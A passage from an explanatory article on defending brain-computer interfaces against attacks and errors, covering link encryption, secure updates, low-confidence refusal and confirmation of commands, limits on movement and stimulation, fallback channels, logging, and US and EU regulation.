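| Signed updates | Unauthorised changes to the software | A backdoor already present when the manufacturer signs the decoder |
| Refusal to act when uncertain | Inputs that leave the decoder undecided | Confident errors and replayed commands |
| Confirmation of important commands | Occasional wrong decisions | An attacker who can also force the confirmation |
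| Limits on movement or stimulation | Physical injury | A false message or diagnosis |
| Fallback channel | Loss of communication | Harm that occurs before anyone switches to it |
| Logs and clinician review | Repeated faults that nobody noticed at the time | A single harmful command |

### Securing links and updates

Encryption hides the data on a wireless link, and authentication lets the receiver reject data from an unknown sender. Each message also needs a counter or similar feature that makes it valid only once, because the receiver could otherwise accept a replayed copy of an old message. Bagley and colleagues also recommend remote attestation, in which a device proves that it is running approved software before the receiver accepts its data. Newer versions of Bluetooth can check how far away the other device is, which makes it harder to relay messages from a distance.

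These protections use power, which is scarce in an implant. A survey that Schroder and colleagues reproduce found that none of seven devices encrypted data. The same research group built an eighth device, HALO, which supported encryption and stayed below a safety limit of 15 milliwatts. This is an engineering measurement, not a patient trial, but it suggests that power limits don't rule out encryption.

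An implant may stay in the body for more than a decade, so Schroder and colleagues want manufacturers to provide software updates without surgery. But attackers could target a wireless update system. The researchers recommend checking each update when it is downloaded, transferred and installed, and restoring the previous version if the update fails. They would also separate permission to view data from permission to change settings.

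One suggested safeguard is to let patients switch off wireless connections when they don't need them. This would reduce exposure to attacks, but a paralysed person may need the interface itself to operate the switch. A doctor may also be unable to reach the implant in an emergency if the connection is off. A carer or clinician would therefore need another way to restore access.

None of this protects the electrodes from radio signals. Shielding helps, but enough of it would make a headset heavy and awkward. Filters can remove interference outside the frequency range of brain rhythms but not a false signal inside it. Bagley and colleagues consider detectors for this kind of interference more practical, although nobody has yet adapted them to these devices.

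### When the decoder should refuse or ask

A decoder can take no action when no class is clearly ahead. The linear decoder from the earlier examples, which is right 75% of the time, illustrates the possible drawback. Its average score is about 1.0 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 1.48. Suppose it acts only when the score is above 1 or below −1.

| | Trials it acts on | Accuracy when it acts | Wrong actions per 100 trials |
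|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, always acts | 100% | 75% | 25 |
| No attack, may refuse | 59% | 85% | 9 |
| Attack, always acts | 100% | 47% | 53 |
| Attack, may refuse | 50% | 46% | 27 |

Without an attack, refusing to act on low-confidence outputs prevents nearly two-thirds of the wrong actions, but the user has to repeat about four commands in ten. Under attack, refusal halves the number of wrong actions, but the actions still carried out are no more likely to be correct. A larger perturbation would make the decoder give wrong outputs with high confidence, so refusal would help less.

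Refusing to decode a signal is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A stationary wheelchair should usually stay where it is, but one that is already moving needs a rule for slowing down. For a seizure detector, a refusal should probably alert a nurse, since treating it as "no seizure" could be dangerous.

Asking the user to confirm a command reduces ordinary errors more efficiently. Suppose the decoder is right 90% of the time, for both commands and confirmations, and its errors are independent. Each attempt has an 81% chance of carrying out the right command and a 1% chance of carrying out a wrong one. The other 18% of the time, the user starts again. About 1.2% of the commands the decoder eventually carries out are wrong, compared with 10% without confirmation. But each command takes about 2.4 times as long, if confirming takes as long as choosing.

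This delay would be exhausting for someone spelling a sentence, so it makes more sense to ask for confirmation only before actions such as sending a message or driving towards a staircase. The confirmation should also use a different signal where possible, such as an eye movement or a muscle the user can still control, because an attacker who can force the decoder to output "left" may also be able to force it to output "yes".

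Schroder and colleagues suggest that a device should stop when it detects an adversarial input and ask the patient what to do next. But if the patient can answer only through the same decoder, the answer is no more trustworthy than the original command. A detector like the one in the earlier example would also interrupt the patient about every 20 seconds.

### Limits, fallback channels and review

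Limits on movement work even if the decoder is completely wrong. A wheelchair can have a low top speed and sensors that stop it at a drop, and a robotic arm can have a maximum force. A stimulator needs a cap on the strength and rate of its pulses, because Bagley and colleagues warn that hostile stimulation could cause a seizure. The cap should be in hardware or protected software, or an attacker who gains access to the settings could raise it. But tight limits make a wheelchair less useful, and some patients may need stronger stimulation as their condition changes.

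A fallback channel lets the user communicate if the decoder fails. It can be as simple as a letter board that a carer reads by following the user's eyes. For a patient with no remaining movement, a carer could regularly ask questions whose answers they both know. Several wrong answers in a row would be a reason to distrust the decoder before concluding that the patient is confused or unaware. Correct answers are less informative, because an attacker could alter only the answers to other questions.

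Logs should record the signal, the decoder's output, the resulting action and the software version, so that an investigator can work out where an error began. If the log stores only the signal that reached the network, it won't show changes made before that point. An independent copy from the amplifier would help identify those changes, but not interference that entered at the electrodes. Full recordings are also sensitive because EEG can identify a person, and a large archive would be a target for theft.

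Tu proposes a framework for following patients with implants from before surgery until they stop using the device. A new problem would trigger a review in which clinicians confirm it, look for the cause, escalate it if necessary and record the outcome. The framework covers clinical safety in general, but these reviews could also catch some attacks, especially if the reviewers examined the logs. Tu writes that the framework needs testing at several hospitals before it can inform formal guidance.

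### What the law requires

In the United States, implanted brain-computer interfaces belong to Class III, the highest-risk group of medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued cybersecurity recommendations in 2014, but Schroder and colleagues explain that they were not binding. A law passed in 2022 requires manufacturers to submit cybersecurity information with applications for new devices, plan how to deal with flaws found after a device goes on sale, and list its software components. The law covers devices that can connect to the internet and does not specifically require testing against adversarial perturbations.

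The FDA's more detailed guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can meet the legal requirements in other ways. Its cybersecurity guidance recommends measures such as authentication, encryption, logging and secure updates. Separate guidance from 2021 covers testing of implanted interfaces for people with paralysis or amputations. Draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, covers threats including poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model.

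The EU AI Act addresses adversarial attacks more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. These duties are binding, but the article sets no perturbation budget or minimum accuracy under attack. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail.

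The Act generally treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Under the version passed in 2024, Article 15 applies to such devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check the amended text for the current date.

A headset sold for games or meditation may fall outside medical-device law. Schroder and colleagues note that the EU regulates brain-computer interfaces without a medical purpose as consumer products. Someone could still use such a headset to control equipment at home, and several of the demonstrated attacks worked on consumer headsets.

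Schroder and colleagues want regulators to demand proof that manufacturers have trained their models against adversarial attacks. Manufacturers could easily satisfy such a rule with weak training, and it could encourage them to accept lower everyday accuracy for little protection. Regulators would get better evidence by requiring the results of a strong attack test, together with accuracy on unaltered recordings from the intended users. This would also leave manufacturers free to choose the defence.
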